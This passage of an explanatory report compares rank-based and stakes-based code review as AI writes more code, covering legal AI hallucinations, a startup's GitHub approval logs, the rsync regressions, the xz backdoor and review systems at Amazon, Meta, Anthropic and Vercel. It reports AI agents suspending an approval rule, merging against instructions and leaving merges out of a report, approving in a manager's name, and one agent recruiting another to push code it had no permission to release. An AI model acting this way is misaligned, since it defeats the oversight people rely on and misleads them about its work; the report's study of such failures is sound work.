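Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains the main public list of these incidents. It contained 2,334 cases from around the world by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI models and tools. Some of the fall may reflect a delay in finding recent decisions. Charlotin also thinks the total is fairly small.

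Vaquill AI counted 1,492 US entries in the database on October 12, 2026. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587, about 39%, involved lawyers. So a law licence doesn't prevent these errors, but these counts don't show how much it helps, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers from an October 2025 copy of the database. She looked up the size of each firm herself. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices, another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two were firms with more than 1,000.

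This pattern has several possible explanations. Small practices make up much of the American legal profession, so they would account for many of the errors even if they were as careful as large firms. Lawyers who work alone also have no colleague to check their citations, and they may be more likely to get caught. Pfefferkorn found that 56% of the cases involved the plaintiff's lawyers and 31% the defendant's. If small plaintiffs' firms often face larger defence firms with the staff to look up every citation, their opponents will catch more of their mistakes.

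This is weak evidence about seniority, since a lawyer practising alone could have thirty years' experience or one. Pfefferkorn mentions that one lawyer, who had two cases in her sample, joined the bar only in 2024, but a single example isn't enough to show that new lawyers err more often.

### Why the database can't compare juniors and seniors

Even if Charlotin recorded how long each lawyer had practised, the database wouldn't give error rates, because it doesn't include filings without errors. Suppose it listed twice as many experienced lawyers as new ones. If experienced lawyers had filed four times as many AI-assisted documents, they would have made errors half as often as new lawyers. If both groups had filed the same number, experienced lawyers would have made errors twice as often.

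The list also leaves out many errors. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a case only if a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing, and says that the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger. The list omits mistakes that a colleague catches before filing, as well as those that the firm quietly corrects afterward without comment from the judge. Large firms may be better at catching mistakes before filing and at correcting them afterward, but only catching them before filing protects the court from the error.

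An entry may also give little indication of who made the mistake. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a 2025 case in Utah, an unlicensed law clerk used ChatGPT, and neither of the client's lawyers reviewed the document before filing it. Charlotin lists the responsible party as "Lawyer". That correctly records who had to answer for the filing, but anyone using it to measure lawyers' own use of AI would count the clerk's mistake as a lawyer's. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the person who signed the motions was junior to the partner who had used ChatGPT, so sorting errors by the signer's rank would attribute the partner's error to someone more junior.

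A proper comparison would need a large random sample of filings, with a record of who wrote each part, whether they used AI, and how long they had practised. If 0.6% of senior lawyers' filings and 1.2% of junior lawyers' filings contained a fake citation, researchers would need about 3,900 filings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than twenty times as many filings as Morgan Lewis's 28 lawyers checked.

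## What happens when a project's leader can skip review?

Court filings rarely show which lawyer added a mistake. Software teams keep fuller records. Platforms such as GitHub, where many teams store and review their code, record which account submitted each change and which account approved it. An administrator can set whether changes on the platform need approval. The administrator is often the head of the team, who can therefore switch off the rule for her own work.

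### Agents with the boss's account

Adam Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents for credit funds. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes the product's first twelve weeks, when Manji ran many AI coding agents at once through his own GitHub account. The team's two other engineers also used agents. By Manji's count, agents were involved in about 84% of the 786 changes the team merged into the shared code.

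Bashi was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects its customers' data. An auditor could ask who had approved any given change to the code. SOC 2 doesn't require a second person to approve each change, but the team chose to offer such approvals as its evidence. The team makes its releases from a version of the code called the main branch. Its rule allowed a change into that branch only if the change had passed an automated test and an account other than the author's had approved it.

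The rule came into force in stages. These figures leave out routine updates by a bot:

| Period in 2026 | Could administrators merge without approval? | Merges | Approved beforehand by a second account |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 to September 27 | Yes, until September 25 | 391 | 127 |
| September 28 to October 2 | Only by suspending the rule | 59 | 41 |
| October 3 to 16, main branch only | No | 263 | 263 |

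In the first period, 264 of the 391 merges had no prior approval from a second account, though 379 had passed the automated test beforehand. Manji doesn't count the 264 as breaches, because the team had not yet started working under the rule.

Manji's account, and any agent using it, could both approve work under the rule and change the rule itself. On September 25, an agent extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later, another agent lifted it, and that agent and its helpers merged nine changes before restoring it.

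The team began working under the rule the following Monday, and the suspensions continued. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change, and restored the requirement ten seconds later. During a security repair that began the next day, the agents' scripts switched the rule off for administrators before each merge and back on right after. The team recorded this as an emergency exception. Of the 17 merges that broke the rule that week, 13 got an approval later and four never did.

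From October 3, the rule stayed on. All 263 merges into the main branch had passed the test and had an approval from a second account. But for 71 of them (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval from Manji's account.

### What do the 71 approvals show?

The 71 changes all came from the other two engineers' accounts, so Manji was supposed to be the reviewer. He had deliberately set up a routine in which one of his agents reviewed the engineer's change, confirmed that it had passed the test, and submitted the approval in his name. Sometimes Manji had made the decision himself and the agent only passed it on. At other times, he left the decision to agents that he had told to look for faults. He kept no record of which approvals he had decided himself, and GitHub's log looks the same in both cases.

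Manji may have considered all 71 changes himself, so the figures don't show that they went in without a second person looking at them. In the 19 days from September 28, agents submitted 86 approvals through his account, or between four and five a day, which one person could manage. No one can tell from the log whether he considered them, although the team had adopted the rule so that they could tell. In 57 of the 71 cases, an agent had also worked on the change, so GitHub could show one colleague checking another's work when agents had done most or all of both the work and the checking.

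For the other 192 merges, the approval came from an engineer's account, and Manji's agents had submitted 185 of those changes. So once nobody could skip the rule, the leader's own work went to a second person's account. The weakest evidence was for his reviews of other people's work, but a manager who gives more weight to senior people's approvals would have trusted those reviews most.

The engineers' approvals weren't purely human either. One of the two told Manji that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and usually read much of the change, "but not every line". The engineer at least described a human decision, whereas nobody can now reconstruct one for Manji's 71.

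The study covers one company, three people and two weeks of full enforcement. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to describe, and manages the two engineers he surveyed. He had transcripts only from his own agents, so he couldn't check whether agents also submitted some of the engineers' approvals. He also counted approvals rather than bugs, so the study is no evidence that the 71 changes contained more errors than the rest. Still, most of what he reports is unflattering to him and his company, which makes it easier to believe.

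Some of this may also become awkward for the company. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product. Manji expects an auditor to read the approvals for these changes as his own decisions, and he plans to disclose that agents submitted them.

### Keeping agents away from the rule

A manager whose account can approve work, merge it and change the rule can override that rule with or without AI, so Manji doesn't think agents created a new kind of weakness. But with agents, overriding the rule became quick and routine.

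Telling the agents not to use it didn't work reliably. In August, an agent with written instructions to research a question and take no action merged two changes and did not mention the merges in its report. Manji later wrote 45 standing corrections for his agents to follow. Technical controls fully enforced only three of them, and 35 were only text.

Manji proposes giving each agent role its own account, so that the log shows when an agent acted. Only approvals from a list of named people would count, and only people could change the rule. If the rule was suspended, the team would record who or what suspended it and why. When a decision needs human judgement, the person would approve the change from an account that no agent can use. Manji also suggests regularly checking GitHub's records, as he did for the study, to see whether each merge had prior approval, because the settings show only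 the current rule.

These proposals would have prevented the script on September 29 from setting the required approvals to zero, and Manji would have had to approve the 71 changes himself, but they wouldn't have made him read the code first. Most of the proposals are untested. Three days after the study ended, the agents were still using his account, though he intended to adopt the most important proposals before the audit.

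### A very experienced maintainer breaks some backups

Bashi at least had two other engineers who could review the lead's work. Many widely used free programs depend on one or two people. Andrew Tridgell, a software engineer with 40 years' experience, maintains rsync, a program he co-created that companies and individuals use to copy files and make backups.

On May 20, 2026, he released a version that fixed six security flaws, each described in *rsync 3.4.3 released* (Tridgell, 2026). Users soon found that some backups had stopped working. Programmers call this a regression, a fault in which an update breaks something that used to work. The fixes also caused trouble in Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, whose makers issued a correction on June 8 because their own rsync security update had introduced several regressions (*USN-8349-2*, 2026).

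Many people blamed AI for the regressions because Tridgell had been using Claude, but he gives a different account. Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code* quotes a blog post in which he says he used AI for the "grunt work" of writing a new set of automated tests, which he designed himself and reviewed in full. He says he had concentrated on the security fixes, and that neither the existing tests nor his manual checks covered the valid but uncommon uses of rsync that broke.

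Tridgell also said he turned to AI because so many security reports, many of them AI-generated, were arriving that rsync needed far more testing and protection than before. He is retired and, in a passage that OSnews quotes, says he would "rather be out sailing than working on rsync security issues".

There is some evidence that rsync's security releases caused regressions before AI was involved. In January 2025, Dariqq, in *[PATCH] gnu*, submitted an update to another software project that was needed to fix regressions from rsync's previous big security release. According to *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* (2026), that release contained no changes made with Claude.

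The same analysis compares the number of bugs reported for each release with the number of changes in it. The May 2026 release had 23 reported bugs and 34 changes, 28 of which were made with Claude. That rate is higher than in about three-quarters of the 35 releases made without Claude, but lower than in nine of them. The previous release, which also included some work by Claude, had a fairly low rate.

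This comparison is too rough to clear AI of blame. It counts a trivial bug the same as a failed backup, and it includes only two releases with AI-assisted changes. It also dates from June, when users had spent only a few weeks finding bugs in the May release, compared with years for most of the others.

The lack of a second reviewer may not be to blame either. It isn't clear whether anyone besides Tridgell reviewed the security fixes before the release, but another programmer might have known no more than he did about the unusual ways people had set up their backups. Someone who used rsync in one of those ways could have found the problem just by trying the new version.

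Tridgell (2026) apologised when he announced the repaired version in *rsync 3.4.4 released, regression fixes*. He also invited volunteers to test the next security release before it came out, provided that someone he trusted could vouch for them. That release followed in August and fixed 33 more flaws (Tridgell, 2026, *rsync 3.5.0 released with fixes for 33 CVEs*), but it too had regressions. Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.5.1 Fixes Path Regressions, Adds Protocol 33* (2026) lists several that needed repair in September. The extra testers may have caught others before the release, but nobody has published a count.

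Outsiders had already helped in another way, by reporting five of the six security flaws that Tridgell fixed in May. He found the sixth by following up one of their reports. His expertise let him see that the reported flaw was an example of a wider problem.

### When is it right to skip review?

A leader might need the right to override review to get security fixes out quickly. The May release left some users with broken backups for 19 days, but delaying it for more testing would have left six known flaws unfixed for longer, including two that attackers could exploit in ordinary use. Tridgell may well have been right to release it when he did.

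Skipping a review makes sense when waiting for it would cost more than the review would save. Suppose the online shop's payment system starts charging customers twice, which costs £2,000 an hour. The head of the team has written a fix, but nobody else can read it for three hours, so waiting would cost £6,000. If the hurried fix has a 10% chance of containing an error that costs £50,000, and a reviewer would catch half of such errors, the review would save £2,500 on average. She should release the fix now and have someone review it afterwards.

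If the new engineer were the one on duty, and twice as likely to make a serious error, the review would save £5,000. He should also release the fix without waiting. The emergency is the main reason to skip review in this example, and the team head's rank adds little. Giving the override right to the head of the team is therefore a mistake, because the new engineer would not have it in an emergency, while she could use it every other day of the year, when waiting costs the shop almost nothing.

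Companies that allow this also need to make sure the later review happens. At Bashi, nearly a quarter of the merges that broke the rule never got one. Once a fix is live and seems to work, everyone has more urgent work than reviewing it. The company could have the system disable the override until someone has reviewed the last change that used it.

### Earning trust in order to abuse it

In the examples so far, everyone with an override right meant well. In February 2024, someone who had earned such a right through more than a year of helpful work used it to attack other people's computers.

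The target was xz Utils, a set of free file-compression tools included in many versions of Linux. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) follows a contributor who used the name Jia Tan, whose real identity is unknown. Tan first sent a harmless improvement in October 2021, then several more. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran xz as an unpaid hobby and was slow to respond. In 2022, other accounts, probably fake, began to complain about the delays and urge him to hand the project over to someone new. Collin wrote that his resources were too limited and that Tan might have a bigger role in future. By the end of that year, Tan could add code to the project directly, and in March 2023 Tan first published a release.

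The Intercept (2024) reports that Tan, as a co-maintainer, no longer needed anyone's approval to add code. In February 2024, Tan added files that looked like test data but contained hidden code. The next day, Tan published a release package with an altered script that built the hidden code into the finished software. On some common versions of Linux, this created a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

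Tan's power over releases mattered as much as the power to add code. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, point out that the altered script was in the release package but not in the shared code, so a colleague who read every change to the shared code would not have seen it. The test files were in the shared code, but they contained compressed data that a person can't read, and projects like xz normally have many such files.

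About five weeks after the release, Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a server was using an unusual amount of processing power, and traced the cause to xz. He had no role in the project and found the backdoor partly by luck. By then, the backdoored version had reached some test versions of Linux but not most of the servers it was meant for.

Tan would have passed almost any test based on past work, because Tan's contributions before 2024 appear to have been mostly sound. But reviewers can't tell from a track record what someone plans to do once the checks stop. Person-based tiering even helps such an attacker, who only has to do good work until then. Przymus and Durieux warn that increasing automation in software engineering could make such complex and costly attacks simpler.

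A stakes-based rule would have treated Tan's releases the same in 2024 as in 2023. Because so many servers used xz, the rule could have required someone else to compare each release package with the shared code before it went out. That check isn't trivial, because release packages often contain legitimate extra files, and a reviewer would need to know which ones to expect. When the attack came to light, Arch Linux avoided the problem by building xz directly from the shared code instead of from the release package.

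Bashi's rule shows the value of checking the final version. On October 14, an agent combined a chain of eight related changes by merging seven of them into one another in 58 seconds. The rule didn't cover those merges because none touched the main branch. For six of them, the existing approval was for an older version of the code. But GitHub automatically cancelled the combined change's earlier approval, and an engineer had to approve the new version before it could enter the main branch.

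xz had a more basic problem, which was that there was hardly anyone to do the checking. Collin had given Tan more power because he couldn't keep up alone. If the rules had required a second person to approve Tan's releases, that person would have been Collin.

### Do people challenge their leaders?

A rule that sends the leader's work to a second person prevents errors only if that person is willing to object. In the Butler Snow case, a junior colleague handled a partner's fake citations without properly reviewing them.

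Airlines have faced this problem for decades. A captain and a first officer share the cockpit, and while one flies, the other monitors and should speak up about mistakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (1994), examined 37 major accidents and incidents between 1978 and 1990 in which it had found fault with the crew. First officers made 119 errors, 54 of which were failures to monitor or challenge the other pilot. Such failures, by anyone in the crew, contributed to 31 of the 37 cases. The mistakes to challenge included 16 occasions, across ten accidents, when captains continued landings they should have abandoned.

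First officers were the monitoring pilot in more than 80% of the cases, so their 77% share of all failures to monitor or challenge is about what you'd expect from their role. It doesn't show that they were especially bad at checking captains.

The 80% figure is better evidence that rank matters. Captains and first officers usually take turns at the controls, so if it made no difference who was checking whom, the captain would have been flying in roughly half of the accidents. Accidents and serious incidents worldwide from 2000 to 2020 show the same imbalance. This may be because first officers hesitate to correct captains, while captains readily correct first officers. It may also be because captains take over when the weather is bad or the landing is difficult. Monitoring pilots may also miss errors for reasons unrelated to rank, such as being busy with paperwork or the flight computer.

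The NTSB's figures show that an airline can put a trained second person next to the captain, with an explicit duty to object, and still have crashes in which nobody objected effectively. They don't show that junior people are useless as checkers, because accident investigations can't count how often a first officer's warning worked. Those flights mostly landed safely.

The evidence on code review is less worrying. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, engineers left about as many comments under a senior author's name as under a junior's. If deference is a problem, a company could hide the author's name. Google tried this in a field experiment, withholding the author's identity in 5,217 reviews by 300 engineers. *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers could often guess it anyway. On a team of three, guessing would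 be trivial, because a change that neither of Bashi's engineers had written could only have come from Manji or his agents.

Those engineers did sometimes find problems in agents' work. One of them ran a new test in an agent-built change repeatedly and found that it failed in three out of five runs, although it had passed Bashi's automated check "by luck". The team fixed it before the merge. Both engineers told Manji that their reviews were most useful when they tried the change against something outside the code, such as real data.

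Another of that engineer's reviews had less effect. On October 16, the engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone fix a figure that could have passed as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged the changes without the fix. Manji doesn't say whether he or an agent decided to merge them, or whether either had noticed the condition. The engineer could have blocked both merges by requesting changes instead of approving, but that may be harder when your manager is waiting for the approval.

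## How do technology companies decide which AI-written code people review?

Bashi required an approval for every change to its main branch. Amazon, Meta, Anthropic and the web-hosting company Vercel merge far more code, and each decides in its own way which code a person reviews.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

On March 5, 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for about six hours, and customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. It was one of four serious incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shop's technology, devoted a weekly operations meeting on March 10 to what had gone wrong.

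According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Treadwell wrote in a briefing note to staff that junior and mid-level engineers needed more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes. Such a rule depends on the author's rank and whether AI helped, but not on what the change could break.

Amazon denied to Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. In a statement on its website, the company also says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false, and that the Financial Times has corrected some of its other claims. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* dates the statement to March 11, the day after the meeting.

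Treadwell's note probably mentioned senior sign-off in some form. But it may have described a plan or one group's practice, and no public evidence shows that Amazon enforced a company-wide rule.

Amazon and the newspapers also disagree about how much AI was to blame. An early version of a document for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and that AI wrote none of the code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

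If that account is right, the reported rule might not have prevented the incident. The AI tool had given the engineer advice, not code, so a colleague would have known AI was involved only if the engineer said so. Amazon hasn't said how senior the engineer was, but anyone who knew the wiki was out of date could have caught the mistake, whatever their rank. Amazon also blames its systems for letting one team's error spread further than it should have. Fixing that would limit the damage from senior and junior engineers' mistakes alike.

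A rule that covers only less senior engineers would also miss a lot of AI-written code. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which senior engineers shipped nearly 2.5 times as much AI-generated code as junior ones. Senior engineers would also have to do the extra reviews, and nearly 30% of them said fixing AI output already used up most of the time it saved, compared with 17% of juniors.

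### Extra checks on critical systems

Amazon also announced a 90-day "code safety reset" that added checks to its most important retail systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* says it covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems that directly affect customers, including ordering and payments. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that changes to these systems needed two reviewers and that engineers had to document them before deployment. Treadwell said the purpose was to add "controlled friction".

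These checks depend on the stakes of the change. A change to the ordering system gets the same checks whether an intern or a department head wrote it, and apparently whether or not they used AI. So Amazon's claim that it introduced no new approvals specifically for engineers who use AI could be true even if it ordered the reset.

A list of critical systems is easy to apply because nobody has to judge each change. It is also crude, since without exceptions even a corrected comment in the payment code would need two reviewers. That may be acceptable for 90 days after a six-hour outage, but a permanent rule would take up a lot of reviewers' time.

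Amazon had already tightened review at AWS, its cloud-computing business. Nolan, citing the Financial Times, reports that AWS had an outage in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Amazon attributed the outage to user error. In its response, Amazon says it has since introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". This requirement depends on whether an engineer can affect the live service, not on rank.

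The 90 days after the March meeting ended in early June. Amazon doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it lifted the retail controls then, or how many incidents happened while they were in force. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the extra reviewers were worthwhile.

In October, Amazon published a memo to its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. In it, Terkowitz (2026) says that Amazon prefers to judge engineers by long-term outcomes, and that counts of code changes and reviews can do harm if managers turn them into targets. An engineer could meet a review target by approving changes without reading them. Long-term outcomes would also be a better basis than job level for person-based tiering, though Terkowitz admits that they are slow to appear and hard to measure.

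### How Meta's RADAR decides

Meta has published much more detail about its system, RADAR, which stands for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. Adams and colleagues describe a series of checks, and a change that fails any of the checks that apply to it goes to a human reviewer:

1. RADAR identifies the source of the change. It separates human authors from automated sources, which include AI agents working from prewritten prompts for jobs such as removing unused code. Some automated tools use fixed rules and no AI. Meta can vet such a tool once and then skip the risk score and AI review for its changes.
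2. RADAR excludes some code whatever the source, including open-source code and anything that another policy says needs extra review.
3. The Diff Risk Score, a model that predicts which changes will cause incidents, ranks the change against others. Only changes below a set level of risk continue.
4. A language model reads the code. It must find that every edit belongs to a safe category, such as documentation or added tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A possible logic error or security hole sends the change to a person.
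5. The automated tests that Meta runs on new code must give acceptable results.

The default risk limit depends on who or what wrote the change. A human author's change can skip human review only if it is among the lowest-risk 5% of changes. The limit is 20% for most AI sources and 50% for AI prompts on an approved list. An approved AI agent's change can therefore skip review when Meta would send the same change to a reviewer if a person had written it. This makes some sense because each approved prompt does one narrow job repeatedly and has a measured record at it, while a human author might submit anything.

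Human authors must also hold an eligible job, such as software engineer, data scientist or engineering manager, or have committed more than ten changes in the past year. Software engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. Authors also need a link to an on-call rotation, the group of people who take turns responding when a service breaks.

These criteria exclude newcomers and people with no responsibility for the service, but they give little weight to seniority. An intern with three months at Meta and a manager with ten years there face the same 5% limit. Neither has to show that their past changes were sound, so Meta tests them less strictly than it tests its AI agents.

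If a human author's change passes, it can go live immediately and a colleague reviews it later. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether to waive that later review too. The author can still ask for a human reviewer at either point. Approved changes from automated sources go live after a delay, so that a person can reject them first.

Teams can change some of these limits. One part of Meta has relaxed the risk-score limit for automated changes so far that it has almost no effect, leaving the AI reviewer to do most of the screening. RADAR's first-stage pass rate for human authors is 26%, well above 5%. Either many teams have loosened the default, or Meta calculates the rate only for changes that had already cleared some of the checks. A manager who wants faster releases could weaken review by raising a limit, without formally exempting anyone.

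### Are RADAR's changes safer?

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them into the shared code. Adams and colleagues report that engineers undid RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and that these changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of others.

These figures don't show that RADAR reviews code better than a person does, because Meta chose the changes for their low risk. Similarly, patients a nurse treats for colds would die less often than patients in intensive care even if the nurse did nothing for them.

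The risk score could produce much of the difference by itself. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes cause the remaining 40% of incidents, so the incident rate is 13.5 times as high in the flagged group. Meta could have seen the same gap even if a reviewer had approved the safer 90% without reading them. RADAR usually has a stricter limit and also excludes some sensitive code, so even a fiftyfold difference could come from selection alone.

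RADAR may also look slightly better than it is because Adams and colleagues divide its reverts and incidents by all the changes it reviewed, although it landed only 62% of them. People may have merged many of the remaining 38% later. But if none of those went live, RADAR's revert rate per live change would be a little over half that of other changes instead of a third, and its incident rate would be about 1/31 instead of 1/50.

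The one piece of evidence about what human reviewers would have done is in a footnote. Adams and colleagues write there that experts examined all the incidents and, apparently, thought a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, automating those reviews caused no additional incidents at Meta. But the footnote is a single ambiguous sentence, and it doesn't include the number of incidents or how the experts decided. The paper doesn't give Meta's overall incident rate either, so readers can't tell whether a fiftieth of it means two incidents or two hundred.

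Meta also raised the risk limit during the rollout, from the lowest-risk 25% of changes to the lowest-risk 50%. RADAR then began to approve changes that people used to read, so a comparison of incidents before and after would have been useful. The paper reports an approval rate of 60.31% after the change, but no earlier rate and no statistical test. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety remained stable, but they published safety figures only for all 535,290 changes together, which could hide a rise in incidents after the limit was raised.

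The speed figures also have problems. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. They also report a 35% fall in the median time changes spend waiting for and in review, which is more believable, although they don't give the full model behind their estimates.

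Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time as the risk limit. They add that engineers can fix a fault without anyone recording an incident, and can revert a change as a precaution. Their division between human and AI authors is also unclear, because people use AI to help write changes that they submit as their own. Amazon's reported rule would have had the same trouble deciding what counts as AI-assisted.

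Meta could settle much of this by sending a random half of the changes that pass every check to human reviewers, then comparing the incidents from each half over the next few months. The paper is decent evidence that a company can stop reading a large number of carefully chosen changes without an obvious disaster, but it provides little evidence about how much further Meta could raise the limit.

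### Anthropic reads a sample of what its AI approves

Claude writes and reviews most of the code at Anthropic. Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (August 2026) that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges. Engineers now ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and human review became the bottleneck.

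Anthropic divides its code into tiers by risk and decides which tiers AI can review alone. It keeps human review for regulated or critical code, and some entire codebases require a person's approval. For other code, several AI agents review each change, each looking for a different kind of problem. Clinton doesn't mention the author's rank as a factor.

People then read a risk-weighted sample of the changes the AI approved, so riskier changes are more likely to be read. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI reviewers approve 900 styling changes and 100 database changes in a week, and that people have time to read 50. A simple random sample would include about five database changes. If each database change were nine times as likely to be chosen as a styling change, the sample would include about 25. If four of the 100 database changes contained serious faults, the chance of choosing at least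 one of those four would rise from about 19% to 69%.

Someone still has to recognise the fault, and the change may already be live by then. Anthropic would also learn less about styling changes, which matters if it has wrongly put something dangerous in that tier. But if staff can read only 50 changes, a weighted sample is a much better use of their time.

Anthropic also tests new AI reviewers before trusting them. They start in what it calls shadow mode, posting comments for people to approve, and the security team tries to get deliberately malicious changes past them. Few companies seem to test senior engineers this way before letting them review alone.

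Clinton estimates that the automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. These bugs had got past the review process of the time, so catching a third of them would be an improvement. But the AI reviewers have access to information about past incidents, and unless Anthropic removed it for the test, the reviewers may have recognised bugs that they would have missed the first time.

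Clinton argues that several narrow reviewers are better than one because they don't share biases and blind spots, but this claim is probably too strong if they all run on Claude. In Song's experiment with planted errors, a second review by the same model found fewer errors than a review by another company's model. Giving each reviewer a separate job should help, but reviewers built on one model could still misunderstand the same piece of code.

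One incident shows why Anthropic also limits what agents can do. An agent that investigates faults had no permission to release code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review stopped the change. Clinton concludes that companies should limit an agent's access and actions instead of relying on its instructions. Manji drew much the same lesson at Bashi.

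Anthropic hasn't published how large its samples are, how many bad approvals they turn up, or whether incidents have become more or less common. It also sells the AI system that does the reviewing. The article usefully describes a stakes-based system, but it gives outsiders little evidence for judging the results.

### Vercel compared reviewed and unreviewed changes

In a smaller trial, Vercel changed the review rules for one large codebase, which contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards. Engineers submit more than 400 changes a week to it, and every one used to need a person's approval. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that reviewers had approved more than half of these changes without a single comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

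A language model now labels each change as high or low risk from its title, description and code. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure are high risk and need human review. Changes to styling, documentation, tests and features that are switched off are low risk, and an AI agent can approve them. Some rules override the model. Any change to 100 or more files counts as high risk, and a person always reviews changes to certain protected files.

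Vercel never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors or placeholder accounts, however harmless the changes look. But it doesn't seem to give senior people any more privileges than other authors it trusts.

Vercel introduced the system in stages. The model first labelled changes without affecting what happened to them, and staff spent about three weeks improving its instructions. Next, engineers could see the labels and report mistakes. Only then did low-risk changes start to go through without review. These were the results for low-risk changes:

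| Low-risk changes | Number | Later reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Merged without human review | 671 | 0 |
| Merged after human review | 513 | 2 (0.39%) |

The comparison is fairer than Meta's because all the changes had the same low-risk label. Vercel calls the reviewed changes a control group, but the reviews were voluntary, not randomly assigned. Engineers may have asked for review when they were less sure of their work, which would make the unreviewed changes look safer. There were also only two reverts. Even if review made no difference and was assigned at random, both would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

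Reverts of the unreviewed changes were rare in the trial, and Vercel calculates that the true rate is probably below 0.6%. If the rate were that high and a reviewer who costs $20 per change caught half of the bad ones, review would pay for itself only when a bad change cost more than about $6,700. A cosmetic error, such as the wrong shade of grey on a button, costs less than that.

A security fault mislabeled as low risk could do far more harm. The model labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk. About one security change in twelve can therefore go through unread, unless another rule catches it. Some of these may be harmless, but 671 changes are too few to reveal a disaster that happens once in several thousand. The model labels a change low risk when it finds no evidence of risk in the code, whereas the medical software standard has the opposite default.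 However, Vercel has tuned the model to err toward unnecessary reviews rather than missed dangers.

The benefit to risky changes may matter more than the time saved on safe ones. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 changes a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. These results are roughly what Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model would predict. However, Vercel, which sells AI tools for developers, made only a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company may explain part of the results.

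Reviewers had more time under the new system, but they still rubber-stamped about 12% of high-risk changes, as they had before. Only one rollback during the trial involved an incident. It came from a change to how the site redirects visitors, which the model had labelled high risk and sent to a person, who approved it.

### What each system would do with the payment change

Suppose the new engineer and the head of the online shop's team submitted their identical forty-line payment changes at each of these companies. Under the Amazon rule that the Financial Times reported, only the new engineer would need sign-off. Under Amazon's reset, both changes would need two reviewers, because the payment system was on the list. Vercel would label both high risk and send them to a person, and Anthropic would probably do the same if it counted payment code as critical.

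Meta might treat the two engineers differently at first, because someone three weeks into the job may not have joined an on-call rotation yet. But the head's change would probably need a reviewer too. Retrying a failed payment changes what the software does, so it is unlikely to be among the safest 5% of changes or fit the AI reviewer's safe categories.

Meta and Vercel both deny automatic approval to some authors based on facts about them. For everyone else, automatic approval depends on the change itself. None of the systems these companies acknowledge gives senior staff a general exemption.

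| System | What it considers about the author | What it considers about the change | What triggers human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's sign-off rule, as reported (Amazon denies it) | Rank | Whether AI helped | A junior or mid-level engineer submits an AI-assisted change |
| Amazon's 90-day reset | Nothing reported | Which system it affects | The change affects one of about 335 critical systems |
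| Meta's RADAR, human authors | Job, experience and on-call duty | Type of code, risk score, AI review and tests | The author doesn't qualify or the change fails any check; some changes that pass get a later review |
| Meta's RADAR, AI agents with set prompts | Record over the past 60 days | The same checks, with a looser risk limit | The agent's record is too poor or the change fails any check |
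| Anthropic | Nothing described | Risk tier of the code | The code is critical or regulated, or the change falls into the risk-weighted sample |
| Vercel | Whether the author is new or unknown | Subject, number of files and protected files | The change is high risk or affects protected files, or the author is untrusted |

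## How are stakes judged in advance, and how does that fail?

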